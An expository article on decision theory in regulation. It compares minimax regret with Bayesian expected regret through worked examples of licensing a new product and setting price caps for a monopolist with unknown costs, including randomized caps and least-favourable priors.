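# Minimax regret and Bayesian expected regret in regulating an unknown technology

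## What do the two criteria ask a regulator to do?

Minimax regret and Bayesian expected regret are criteria for choosing a policy without knowing all the facts that determine how well it will work. Both come from decision theory, and economists have applied them to regulation, where such uncertainty is common. An agency may have to cap a monopolist's price without knowing the monopolist's production costs, or decide whether to license a new product before anyone knows how much good or harm it will do.

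In this literature, regret is the difference between what a fully informed regulator would have achieved and what the actual regulator achieves. A regulator who follows minimax regret works out the largest regret each policy could lead to and chooses the policy for which it is smallest. A Bayesian regulator assigns probabilities to the possible facts and chooses the policy with the smallest expected regret. The two criteria can lead to different rules for the same technology.

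### The regulator, the policy and the state

Guo and Shmaya (2025), in *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, model the problem as a game. The regulator announces and commits to a policy. The firm, which knows its own costs and the demand for its product, then chooses a quantity and a price. The regulator sees the quantity and price but not the costs. The regulator's payoff is a weighted sum of the firm's profit and consumers' surplus (the value buyers get from the product beyond what they pay for it), with no more weight on profit than on consumers' surplus.

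A *policy* is what the regulator commits to, such as a price cap, a subsidy schedule or a limit on sales. A *state* is one complete description of what the regulator does not know. In Guo and Shmaya's model, a state consists of a demand curve and a cost function, and there are infinitely many states because the regulator knows only the most that any buyer would pay. The unknown *technology* is the part of the state that describes what firms can produce at what cost or, for a new product, its benefits and harms.

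An example with three states and three policies shows how the criteria work. Suppose a firm wants to sell a new product that may turn out to be harmful, mixed or beneficial. The regulator can ban it, allow a limited release to a small group of users, or permit it outright. The payoffs below are invented and measure the net benefit to the public, in millions of dollars, compared with a world without the product.

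| Payoff | Harmful | Mixed | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited release | −20 | 10 | 30 |
| Permit | −100 | 5 | 90 |
| *Best attainable* | *0* | *10* | *90* |

Each figure already accounts for how firms and buyers react to the policy. Guo and Shmaya likewise evaluate a policy by assuming that the firm chooses its most profitable response and, if several are equally profitable, the one that is worst for the regulator.

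The bottom row is the *complete-information payoff*, the payoff the regulator would get by choosing the best policy for the true state. Write u(x, s) for the payoff of policy x in state s. Then the complete-information payoff is

B(s) = the largest u(x, s) over all policies x.

### Regret, state by state

The *regret* of policy x in state s is the gap between that benchmark and the payoff:

R(x, s) = B(s) − u(x, s).

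Guo and Shmaya describe regret as "money left on the table". A policy's regret in a given state is the best payoff available in that state minus the policy's own payoff. In the beneficial state the best payoff is 90, so a ban has a regret of 90, limited release has 90 − 30 = 60, and permission has 0. A policy's *maximum regret* is its largest regret across the three states.

| Regret | Harmful | Mixed | Beneficial | Maximum regret |
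|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Limited release | 20 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Permit | 100 | 5 | 0 | 100 |

The minimax-regret regulator chooses limited release because that policy's maximum regret, 60, is the smallest figure in the last column. Whatever the product turns out to be, limited release leaves the public at most 60 worse off than if the regulator had had perfect knowledge. A ban could leave it 90 worse off, and outright permission 100. The mixed state does not affect the result because no policy has its largest regret there.

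Here the regulator must choose one of the three policies, but statisticians who use minimax regret usually let the decision maker draw lots between policies as well. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), gives the simplest case, a bet at even money on an event of unknown probability. Taking the bet has a regret of 1 if the event fails to happen, and declining it has a regret of 1 if the event does happen. Tossing a fair coin to decide reduces the expected regret to one half in both states. Similarly, a regulator who could draw lots between limited release and permission, with suitable odds, could bring the maximum expected regret below 60.

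The word "regret" is a little misleading. Savage preferred "loss" because he found "regret" "charged with emotion" and apt to suggest that the decision maker eventually learns how much was lost through the error. A regulator who bans a beneficial product may never find out what it would have done, but the regret in the table is still 90. Psychologists and economists do study regret as a feeling, and Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, adapts the minimax regret rule for people who regret only the mistakes they learn about. Bonanno also distinguishes minimax regret from "regret theory", a model of choice from the 1980s that takes probabilities as given.

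Minimax regret can favor a bold action over a compromise when the bold action offers a large enough gain in one state, though the table might suggest otherwise. In Bonanno's worked example, three actions pay (10, 10, 2), (1, 30, 1) and (4, 18, 7) dollars in three states. Their maximum regrets are 20, 9 and 12, so the rule selects the second action, even though it has the lowest payoff in two states. Choosing either of the other actions would forgo at least 12 dollars in the second state, which is more than the second action forgoes in any state.

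### Expected regret and the prior

A *prior* is a probability distribution over the states, held before any new evidence comes in. It gives each state s a weight p(s), and the weights add up to one. The *Bayesian expected regret* of a policy is its regret averaged with those weights:

expected regret of x = Σ p(s) R(x, s), summed over all states s.

A regulator who thinks the product is probably safe might assign probabilities of 0.2 to harmful, 0.3 to mixed and 0.5 to beneficial. The expected regret of outright permission is then 0.2 × 100 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 21.5, the lowest of the three options. For a more worried regulator, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the ban has the lowest expected regret.

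| | Weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.5: expected payoff | expected regret | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2: expected payoff | expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 48 | 0 | 20 |
| Limited release | 14 | 34 | −4 | 24 |
| Permit | 26.5 | 21.5 | −41 | 61 |

Under Bayesian expected regret, two regulators who agree on every payoff can reach opposite decisions because their priors differ. With a weight of 0.2 on the mixed state, a ban is best when the weight on the beneficial state is below 0.28, limited release is best from 0.28 to about 0.46, and permission is best above that. The minimax-regret choice stays the same because it does not depend on the weights.

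The expected payoff and the expected regret in each row of the table add up to the same number, 48 under the optimistic prior and 20 under the worried one. That is no accident. Minimising expected regret is the same thing as maximising expected payoff, and the proof takes two lines:

Σ p(s) R(x, s) = Σ p(s) B(s) − Σ p(s) u(x, s).

The sum Σ p(s) B(s) does not depend on the policy x, so the policy that minimizes expected regret also maximizes the expected payoff Σ p(s) u(x, s).

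The expected complete-information payoff is the same for every policy, as Guo and Shmaya note, so subtracting it from each policy's expected payoff does not change their ranking. For a Bayesian regulator, minimising expected regret is therefore the same as maximising expected payoff, but writing the objective as regret makes it easy to compare with minimax regret.

### Why the benchmark matters once the average gives way to a maximum

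No such identity holds for maximum regret. When the regulator averages regret, the states have the same weights for every policy, so the benchmark doesn't affect how the policies rank. Maximum regret instead evaluates each policy in the state where its regret is largest, and that state can differ from one policy to the next. The benchmark then differs too, since it is 0 in the harmful state and 90 in the beneficial one.

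The alternative, *maximin payoff*, is to leave out the benchmark and choose the policy whose worst payoff is highest. It gives a different answer in the example.

| | Worst payoff | State where it occurs | Maximum regret | State where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | all three | 90 | beneficial |
| Limited release | −20 | harmful | 60 | beneficial |
| Permit | −100 | harmful | 100 | harmful |

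A maximin regulator bans the product. It ignores the 90 that the public would lose if the product were beneficial, because a ban's payoff in that state is 0, which is no worse than its payoff in any other state. Minimax regret counts the missed benefit as a loss, because it subtracts each payoff from the best attainable payoff in the same state. If the best attainable payoff were the same in every state, maximin and minimax regret would always agree.

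Another odd feature of maximin payoff is that a payment can change the regulator's choice even when no policy affects that payment. In one of Savage's examples, a player in a guessing game must pay a tax in some states and receives a bonus in others, whatever the player does. Savage leaves both out of the loss because no decision affects them. Suppose that in the harmful state the public receives an unrelated windfall of 100 under every policy. The payoffs in that state become 100 for the ban, 80 for limited release and 0 for permission, and the worst payoffs across states become 0, 10 and 0. The maximin regulator now switches from the ban to limited release, although the windfall changes neither the regrets nor any Bayesian ranking of the policies.

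In regulation, maximin payoff may fail to rank policies at all. Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, the earlier version of their paper, point out that the regulator's worst payoff is "zero or less under any policy". In some possible states, the product costs more to make than it is worth to buyers. Even a fully informed regulator could create no surplus in those states, so no policy can guarantee more than zero.

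Many policies guarantee exactly zero surplus in the worst case. Any price cap without taxes or subsidies does, however tight or loose, and so do having no cap and banning the product outright. Buyers purchase only if the product is worth its price to them, and the firm stays out of the market if it would lose money, so neither side can end up below zero. A maximin regulator therefore has no reason to prefer one of these policies to another. Regret distinguishes them, because shutting the firm down causes large regret when the available surplus is large but none when there is no surplus to be had and the benchmark is zero. Guo and Shmaya conclude that the regulator should aim to protect surplus in the situations where there is some to protect.

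The same problem arises inside companies. *Robust Capital Budgeting* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a headquarters that must set an investment budget for a manager who knows more about the project and enjoys running something big. Because the project might yield nothing, a headquarters that maximises its worst-case profit never invests. If headquarters cannot pay the manager to show restraint, minimising maximum regret leads instead to a spending cap. Suppose the best possible project would earn a profit of 50 cents on each dollar, and the worst would lose the whole dollar while the manager kept spending up to the cap. With a budget of 90 and a cap of k, headquarters could forgo at most 0.5 × (90 − k) or waste at most k. These are equal at k = 30, which makes the maximum regret 30, compared with 45 if no investment is allowed and 90 if there is no cap.

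Savage's main objection to maximin payoff was that it can make evidence worthless. Suppose someone is about to use a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it loses 1 unit of utility whether or not it is defective, while using it loses 10 if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. The maximin choice is to replace it, which guarantees −1. Now suppose a free test passes 90% of sound ladders and 5% of defective ones. Following the test yields −1.45 on average if the ladder is defective, which is worse than −1, so the maximin chooser ignores the result and replaces the ladder. The same is true of any test that sometimes passes a defective ladder. Minimax regret instead favors following the test over always replacing the ladder, because following the test has a maximum regret of 0.45, while always replacing has a maximum regret of 2, which occurs when the ladder is sound.

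The ladder has a close counterpart in medicine. Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* compares an established treatment with a known success rate to an innovation with an unknown one. A planner runs a trial of the innovation and must decide in advance how to act on the result. Any rule that sometimes adopts the innovation does worse than the old treatment in the states where the innovation is inferior. The maximin planner therefore keeps the old treatment even if every patient in the trial recovers. The minimax-regret planner roughly follows the common-sense rule of adopting the innovation if its success rate in the trial beats the known rate of the old treatment.

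### Where the criterion came from

The statistician Abraham Wald made worst-case reasoning central to statistics in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), where he proposed choosing the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. In a passage Manski quotes, he defended this as "a reasonable solution" when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. Wald's loss was the negative of the payoff, so his rule, taken literally, was maximin payoff. Savage, reviewing the book in 1951, called that rule "ultra-pessimistic" and instead measured loss from the best attainable payoff in each state, which makes the rule minimax regret. The two rules coincide when the best attainable payoff is zero in every state, and Wald regarded such problems as typical, so the change was smaller than it sounds. Savage reports that Wald, in conversation, credited him with the new version and was "tentatively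 sympathetic" to it.

Savage, who gave minimax regret its modern form, defends it in his 1954 book only as a rule of thumb. He suggests that a group could use it when its members must act together but hold different priors, and he concedes Herman Chernoff's objection that adding an option nobody chooses can change which of the others the rule selects. The same book contains his axioms for rational choice, which imply that a rational person acts as a Bayesian, and he became one of the leading advocates of that approach.

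The Bayesian approach became the norm in the economics of monopoly, mainly through David Baron and Roger Myerson's work in 1982. They assumed that the regulator knows the demand for the product and is unsure only of what it costs the firm to make. Guo and Shmaya applied minimax regret to the same problem, for industries about which the regulator knows so much less that there is "no obvious way to formulate a prior".

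## How do the two choices differ when only a firm's cost is unknown?

When only the firm's cost is unknown, a reader can work out the solution under each criterion by hand. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) gives the Bayesian solution, in which prices and subsidies depend on the cost the firm reports. Guo and Shmaya introduce their analysis with a much simpler version, in which the regulator only sets a price cap. Adding a prior to that version lets us compare the two criteria on the same problem.

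### The cap that minimizes maximum regret

Suppose a single firm can supply a product worth 1 in total to consumers, who all value it equally. Supplying it has a fixed cost c, between 0 and 1, and no cost per unit. Since c never exceeds 1, the product is always worth making. The regulator knows the product's value but not c, cares only about consumers, and sets a price cap k.

The firm will charge the full k, because every consumer is willing to pay it. If c is at most k, the firm covers its cost and consumers keep 1 − k. If c is above k, the firm would lose money, so it stays out and consumers get nothing. A regulator who knew c would set the cap exactly there, which lets the firm break even and leaves consumers with 1 − c. The regret of a cap k is therefore

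(1 − c) − (1 − k) = k − c, if c is at most k,

(1 − c) − 0 = 1 − c, if c is above k.

When the firm produces, the regret k − c is its profit, money that an informed regulator would have kept for consumers. When the firm stays out, the regret 1 − c is value that nobody receives. Guo and Shmaya prove that regret always equals the surplus lost through producing the wrong amount plus 1 − α times the firm's profit, where α is the weight the regulator puts on profit. Here α is zero, so a pound of profit adds as much regret as a pound of lost surplus.

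| Regret | c = 0 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.6 | c = 0.9 | Maximum over all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Cap of 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Cap of 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

A firm with zero cost causes the most regret among firms that produce, because it keeps all of k as profit. Among firms that stay out, regret is greatest when the firm's cost is just above the cap, because production would have created a surplus of almost 1 − k. The maximum regret of a cap is therefore the larger of k and 1 − k, which is smallest at k = 1/2, where both equal 1/2. A cap of 0.4 would limit excess profit to 0.4 but risk losing 0.6 of surplus.

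Guo and Shmaya show that no fixed schedule of prices, taxes and subsidies can bring the maximum regret below 1/2. Call the most revenue a firm could collect under a given schedule k. A firm with no costs will collect that revenue and make a profit of k. A firm with a fixed cost of k can at best break even, so it may stay out, and then consumers lose 1 − k. The two amounts sum to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. A regulator who drew the cap at random could do better. *Robust Auction Design with Support Information* (2023) gives the figure for the mirror-image problem of a seller who does not know what a buyer would pay, where a random price holds the maximum regret to 1/e, or about 0.37, of the highest possible value.

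British energy policy provides an example of each error. Ofgem, which regulates the electricity networks, limits what the network companies can earn, and it set one round of limits for eight years instead of the usual five. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, concluded that the companies had provided a good service but that consumers had paid more than they should have, because Ofgem had set targets too low and budgets too high. The companies earned returns of 9%. The National Audit Office estimated that consumers could have paid at least £800 million less if Ofgem had given more weight to up-to-date evidence on the companies' risk.

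In September 2023 the government made the opposite error. It had capped offshore wind bids in its renewable energy auction at £44 per megawatt hour, down from £46 in the previous round, and kept that cap after developers warned of higher costs, according to the trade publication OE Digital. No offshore developer bid, although up to 5 gigawatts of capacity was eligible. S&P Global reported that Iberdrola, Vattenfall and SSE stayed out because the cap was too low for their projects to be profitable. Onshore wind farms did win contracts at £52.29, as the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Contracts for Difference (CfD) Allocation Round 5* (2023) shows, and offshore developers could wait for the next round. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on a later auction, which had a £113 ceiling in a later year's prices, describes a record result for offshore wind.

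### The cap for a regulator with a prior

A Bayesian regulator starts from a distribution F, where F(k) is the probability that the firm's cost is at most k. Consumers get 1 − k with that probability and nothing otherwise, so the expected payoff is (1 − k)F(k).

Raising the cap slightly has two effects. Consumers pay a little more whenever the firm would have produced anyway, which happens with probability F(k). In exchange, the higher cap occasionally draws in a firm that would have stayed out, and each time it does, consumers gain 1 − k. If f is the density of F, meaning the rate at which F rises with cost, the two effects balance when F(k) = (1 − k)f(k), or

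k + F(k)/f(k) = 1.

The left side is the virtual cost of a firm with cost k, which is its own cost plus an allowance for the extra profit that lower-cost firms earn when the regulator lets it produce. Burga Idrogo (2015), in *Robust Regulation of a Monopolist*, derives the same kind of rule for a regulator who can also tax and subsidize. If F/f rises with cost, every firm below a cut-off produces at full capacity and every firm above it produces nothing. When the product's value is 1 and there is no separate fixed cost or weight on profit, the equation above gives the cut-off. So for the Bayesian, too, a plain price cap does as well here as anything more elaborate.

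A convenient family of priors is F(c) = c^a. With a = 1, all costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A larger a makes high costs more likely, and a smaller one makes low costs more likely. In this family F(k)/f(k) is k/a, so the best cap is

k = a/(1 + a),

which gives 1/3 for a = 1/2, 1/2 for a = 1, and 3/4 for a = 3. The best cap happens to equal the average cost under each of these priors, which is a quirk of the family and no general rule.

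Even the best Bayesian cap keeps many firms out. With a = 3 and a cap of 3/4, the firm stays out 58% of the time, although the product is always worth making. A cap of 1 would bring in every firm, but consumers would gain nothing. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, also find that shutting out the highest-cost firms can be optimal for a Bayesian regulator who can neither tax nor subsidize.

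With a = 1, the Bayesian and the minimax-regret regulator choose the same cap. They still do if the regulator values a pound of the firm's profit at half a pound of consumers' surplus. The minimax-regret cap then rises to 2/3, and the Bayesian caps rise to 1/2, 2/3 and 6/7. The match comes from this example's particular shape, so it doesn't show that minimax regret is just the Bayesian method with all costs equally likely.

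### What each cap costs when the prior is right and when it is wrong

The expected regret of a cap is the average surplus available, 1/(1 + a), minus the expected payoff:

expected regret = 1/(1 + a) − (1 − k)k^a.

For a = 3 and k = 3/4, that is 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.4219, or about 0.145. The table gives this figure for the three caps under each of the three distributions, next to each cap's maximum regret. The true distribution is the one that generates the firm's cost, whatever the regulator believes.

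| | True a = 1/2 (low costs likely) | True a = 1 | True a = 3 (high costs likely) | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1/3 (Bayesian, a = 1/2) | 0.282 | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.667 |
| Cap of 1/2 (minimax regret; Bayesian, a = 1) | 0.313 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.500 |
| Cap of 3/4 (Bayesian, a = 3) | 0.450 | 0.313 | 0.145 | 0.750 |

If a regulator believes that a = 3 and is right, the Bayesian cap of 3/4 has an expected regret of 0.145, against 0.188 for the minimax-regret cap of 1/2. The lower cap reduces the maximum regret from 0.75 to 0.5. If the truth is a = 1/2, most firms have low costs and the cap of 3/4 leaves them large profits, so its expected regret is 0.450, against 0.313 for the cap of 1/2. The minimax-regret cap therefore works like insurance against a wrong prior, raising expected regret by 0.043 if the prior is right and lowering it by 0.137 if a = 1/2.

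A regulator who believes that a = 1/2 sets a cap of 1/3, which is tighter than the minimax regret cap. If the belief is right, expected regret is 0.282, compared with 0.313 under the minimax regret cap. Choosing the minimax regret cap instead raises expected regret by 0.031 and lowers maximum regret from 0.667 to 0.5. Both differences are smaller than in the previous case.

Some of the regret in the table would remain even with the right prior. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) splits the expected regret of any policy into two parts: the expected regret of the best policy for the true distribution, and the extra loss from not using that policy. Of the 0.450 in the bottom-left cell, 0.282 comes from not knowing this firm's costs and 0.168 from the wrong prior. Compared with the other caps in the table, the cap of 1/2 has an extra loss of at most 0.043, the cap of 1/3 at most 0.081,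 and the cap of 3/4 at most 0.168.

The table makes the middle cap look safer than it is, because it includes only three distributions. The difference between the caps of 1/2 and 3/4 depends on the firm's cost c. If c is below 1/2, the firm produces under both caps, and the higher one costs consumers an extra 0.25. If c is between 1/2 and 3/4, the firm produces only under the higher cap, and consumers gain 0.25. If c is above 3/4, the firm stays out under both. So the higher cap is better on average exactly when the cost is more likely to lie between 1/2 and 3/4 than below 1/2.

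Many wrong priors pass that test. If the regulator believes that a = 3 but the truth is a = 2, the cap of 3/4 is no longer optimal, but its expected regret is still lower than that of the minimax regret cap of 1/2, at 0.193 against 0.208. In this family, the cap of 3/4 does better as long as the true a is above about 1.7. If costs are even higher than the regulator thought, with a true a of 6, the expected regrets are 0.098 and 0.135. The minimax regret cap guarantees that regret will not exceed 1/2 at any possible cost, but it guarantees nothing about average regret, and a regulator whose prior is wrong in a mild or lucky way does better by following that prior.

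If the only candidates are a = 3 and a = 1/2, the cap of 1/2 does better on average than the cap of 3/4 once the regulator gives a = 1/2 more than about a 24% chance. But a Bayesian with that much doubt would include it in the prior and choose neither cap. With those weights on the two distributions, the best cap is about 0.64, which does better on average than either.

### How much damage a wrong prior does in general

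There are good reasons to expect a regulator's prior to be wrong. Burga Idrogo mentions a regulator who faces the firm for the first time, and industries where technology shocks shift the distribution of costs. *Procurement without Priors* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2025) adds the cases of new products and of buyers that operate in many different settings, such as local and national government. Published results seem at first to disagree about how much harm a wrong prior does.

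Madarász and Prat (2017), in *Sellers with misspecified models*, find that a seller whose model of buyers' preferences is slightly wrong can suffer large losses that do not vanish as the error shrinks. This happens when the best menu of prices depends on stopping buyers from choosing options meant for very different buyers. A price cap gives a simpler example. Suppose a regulator is certain that the firm's cost is 0.30 and caps the price there. If the cost is 0.30, regret is zero, while a cap of 1/2 would have given the firm a profit of 0.20. If the cost is 0.31, the firm stays out and regret jumps to 0.69, while a cap of 1/2 would have kept it to 0.19.

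Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, reach a more reassuring result. They consider a decision maker who chooses repeatedly among options and learns from the payoffs. The method is Thompson sampling: at each step, draw one possible state at random from current beliefs and take the action that is best in that state. If the payoffs range over an interval of length B and there are H decisions, starting from the wrong prior costs at most

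2 × H² × (distance between the priors) × B.

The distance here is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two priors give to any one event. With five decisions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a distance of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.5 out of a possible total of 5. At a distance of 0.1 the bound reaches the full 5, so it is useful only to a regulator whose prior is nearly right. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that, apart from constant factors, no better bound holds for every pair of priors.

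These findings are compatible because they rest on different measures of the size of an error. A belief that the cost is certainly 0.30 and a belief that it is certainly 0.31 are close in pounds, but they give no common outcome any probability, so by Simchowitz and colleagues' measure they are as far apart as two priors can be. The danger comes mostly from priors that are both wrong and confident. Errors in priors that spread their probability widely do much less harm. For example, a regulator who believes that a = 2.5 when the truth is a = 3 sets a cap of 0.71 instead of 0.75, which adds about 0.001 to the expected regret.

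*The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) calculates how much that confidence hurts a decision maker who can still learn. Its running example is the dose of 5-FU, a chemotherapy drug, for a patient who lacks the enzyme DPD, where a dosing model that leaves out the enzyme recommends the wrong amount. There are eight options, and the prior gives the wrong one a probability of 0.8 and splits the other 0.2 equally among the rest. The odds of the wrong option against the right one are then 28 to 1. The minimum experimenting needed to overturn the prior grows with the logarithm of those odds, which is about 3.3. A prior of 0.99 would raise the odds to 693 to 1 and the logarithm to about 6.5. That is a modest increase in experimenting for so much extra confidence, but a regulator who has to fix a cap once, with no trial period, can't experiment at all and bears the whole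 loss.

A regulator who distrusts the prior also has to decide which error to guard against, and the cautious choice is not always a cap of 1/2. In *Robust Procurement*, Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2025) study a buyer who has a conjectured distribution of the supplier's cost and fears that high-cost suppliers are more common than it implies. The buyer accepts only contracts with the best possible worst-case payoff, and uses the conjecture to choose among them. This buyer purchases more from high-cost suppliers than in Baron and Myerson's solution. Suppose the regulator in the price-cap example knew that the cost could not exceed 0.8. Maximizing the worst-case payoff would then mean a cap of 0.8, which guarantees consumers 0.2 whatever the cost. The minimax-regret cap would still be 1/2, because the regret from setting the cap too high is greatest when the firm has no costs. Bergemann and colleagues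 likewise describe regret-minimizing rules in general as tailored to the lowest-cost firm. If the regulator learned that the cost could not be below 0.4, the minimax-regret cap would rise to 0.7.

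## Does minimax regret amount to using a particular prior?

In the price-cap example, the cap that minimized maximum regret was also the best cap for a Bayesian who thought all costs equally likely. That match was a coincidence, but the two criteria are connected more generally. If the regulator may randomize among policies, then under fairly mild conditions a minimax-regret policy is also a best choice for a Bayesian with one particular prior. This is the *least favourable prior*, which makes the lowest achievable expected regret as high as possible. It usually does not make every state equally likely, and it does not come from evidence about the technology.

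### A game against nature

The connection comes from treating the choice of policy as a game between the regulator and an imaginary opponent, "nature". The regulator picks a policy, or the probabilities for drawing one at random, to make expected regret small. Nature picks a state, or a prior over the states, to make it large. Neither player sees the other's choice before moving.

In the example of the new product that may be harmful, mixed or beneficial, limited release had the smallest maximum regret of the three policies, 60 million dollars. The regulator could instead choose at random, picking limited release with probability 5/7 and outright permission with probability 2/7.

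| Expected regret | Harmful | Mixed | Beneficial | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release | 20 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Permit | 100 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| Lots, 5/7 and 2/7 | 42.9 | 1.4 | 42.9 | 42.9 |

These odds make the expected regret equal in the harmful and beneficial states, and the maximum drops from 60 to 42.9. No other odds can lower it further. If the harmful state has a probability of 3/7 and the beneficial state 4/7, limited release and permission both have an expected regret of 42.9, and a ban has 51.4. Since no policy or mixture of policies has an expected regret below 42.9 under this prior, each must have an expected regret of at least 42.9 in some state.

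The same thing happens in general. Write σ(x) for the probability that the regulator draws policy x, and p(s) for the prior's weight on state s. Then

min over σ of [ max over s of Σ σ(x) R(x, s) ] = max over p of [ min over x of Σ p(s) R(x, s) ].

The left side is the smallest maximum regret that a random policy can achieve, and the right side is the largest value, over all priors, of the minimum expected regret. The easy half of the proof shows that the right side never exceeds the left. For any random policy and any prior, the best single policy under that prior has expected regret no higher than the random policy's, because an average cannot be below its smallest term. The random policy's expected regret under the prior is no higher than its regret in its worst state, because an average cannot be above its largest term.

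Proving that the two sides are equal is harder. John von Neumann proved it in 1928 for games in which both players have finitely many options and may randomize. Savage calls the equality "a remarkable mathematical fact". *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* proves the regret version for a learner who faces finitely many possible environments.

If the product regulator could not randomize and had to pick one policy, the smallest maximum regret would be 60, but the best policy's expected regret would be at most 42.9 under any prior. No prior would therefore account for the figure of 60.

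Savage warned against taking the game literally. He had heard people say that the minimax rule assumes nature is "malevolently opposed" to the decision maker, and he thought this a serious misunderstanding. He found nature's prior useful in the mathematics but saw no convincing interpretation of it. Its main use is to check whether a proposed random policy minimizes maximum regret. The policy does so if, for some prior and some number C, its expected regret is at most C in every state and every policy's expected regret under the prior is at least C. The minimum is then C. The check works even when there are infinitely many policies and states, as in the price-cap example.

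### The random price cap

As before, a cap of k on a firm with cost c has regret k − c if the firm produces and 1 − c if it stays out, and the best fixed cap has a maximum regret of 1/2.

Now let the regulator draw the cap from a density g. If the firm's cost rises slightly, an informed regulator's payoff falls by the same amount. The uninformed regulator's expected payoff falls too, because there are now slightly fewer caps at which the firm will produce, and it falls at the rate (1 − c)g(c). Expected regret therefore stays level as c changes if

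g(c) = 1/(1 − c).

The probabilities have to add up to one. The integral of 1/(1 − k) from 0 to K is −ln(1 − K), which reaches 1 at K = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. So the regulator draws a cap between 0 and 0.632, with higher caps somewhat more likely. If the firm's cost is c, and c is no more than 0.632, consumers get 1 − k for each cap k at or above c:

expected payoff = ∫ (1 − k) × 1/(1 − k) dk, from c to 1 − 1/e, = 1 − 1/e − c,

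expected regret = (1 − c) − (1 − 1/e − c) = 1/e, or about 0.368.

A firm whose cost is above 0.632 never produces, and the regret is then 1 − c, which is less than 0.368.

It remains to find a prior under which no cap does better. Nature's aim is to leave the regulator with nothing to choose between, so that the expected payoff (1 − k)F(k) equals some constant A for every cap in the range. That requires F(k) = A/(1 − k), which starts at A when k is 0 and reaches 1 when k is 1 − A. The surplus available under this prior averages A + A ln(1/A), and the regulator gets A of it, so the expected regret is A ln(1/A). Nature picks the A that makes this largest, which is 1/e, and the expected regret is then also 1/e. The least favourable prior is therefore

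F(c) = 1/(e(1 − c)) for c between 0 and 1 − 1/e,

with a probability of 1/e that the firm has no cost at all. Every cap from 0 to 0.632 has an expected regret of exactly 1/e under it, and higher caps do worse. By Savage's check, 1/e is the smallest maximum regret a random cap can achieve.

| Regret | c = 0 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.6 | c = 0.9 | Maximum over all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
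| Random cap (expected) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

The random cap lowers the maximum regret by about a quarter, but the fixed cap does better whenever the firm's cost is between about 0.13 and 0.5. The fixed cap also has lower expected regret under all three distributions from the price-cap comparison, F(c) = c^a with a equal to 1/2, 1 and 3. Its expected regrets are 0.313, 0.250 and 0.188, against 0.332, 0.300 and 0.210 for the random cap. Part of the reason is that the random cap is tight, averaging only 0.37, so it shuts out a firm with a cost of 0.6 about 92% of the time.

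Dirk Bergemann and Karl Schlag found the same structure in monopoly pricing. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, sets out their solution for a seller who knows only that a buyer's value lies between 1 and some maximum h. The seller draws a price p between h/e and h with density 1/p, and the maximum regret is h/e. If h is 10, prices run from 3.68 to 10 and the maximum regret is 3.68. The best fixed price, 5, has a maximum regret of 5. Nature's prior is an "equal-revenue" distribution, under which every price in that range earns the same expected revenue. Dividing all amounts by h, and replacing the buyer's value with 1 − c and the price with 1 − k, gives the price-cap problem.

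Bergemann and Schlag (2005) studied a seller who has a model of the buyers' values and knows that the truth is near it. The regret-minimizing price is still always random, but the seller can replace the lottery with an equivalent menu of several items. If the firm's cost were c for each consumer it served, instead of a fixed sum, the regulator could let the firm choose among shares of the market, each with a set total revenue. With the right menu, a firm with a cost of 0.4 would choose to serve 49% of consumers for a total of 0.257. Consumers would keep 0.232, an informed regulator would have got them 0.6, and the regret would be 0.368 for certain. This doesn't work with a fixed cost, because a firm that serves half the market still has to pay the whole cost. That is why Guo and Shmaya could show that no fixed schedule brings the maximum regret below 1/2 when the cost may be a fixed sum.

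### What the lottery costs

A Bayesian never needs to randomize, because a random policy's expected payoff is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of the policies it draws from, at least one of which must be at least as high. Randomizing can reduce maximum regret when policies have their largest regrets in different states, because the mixture averages one policy's largest regret with another policy's smaller regret in the same state.

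Savage follows Wald in letting the decision maker choose any mixture of the basic options, since coins, dice and tables of random numbers cost almost nothing. His example is a reader in a rental library who can't decide between two detective stories and can always toss a coin. Guo and Shmaya's monopoly model allows only fixed schedules, not mixtures of them.

Their restriction to fixed caps is easy to defend for a regulator. The figure of 0.368 is an average over the caps that might be drawn, but consumers face only the one that is drawn. If the firm's cost is 0.4, there is a 51% chance that the cap is too low, and the regret is then 0.6. If the cost is 0.05, the chance is only 5%, but the regret is 0.95. For a cost just above zero, the regret after a bad draw is close to 1, the maximum. With the fixed cap of 1/2, regret never exceeds 1/2.

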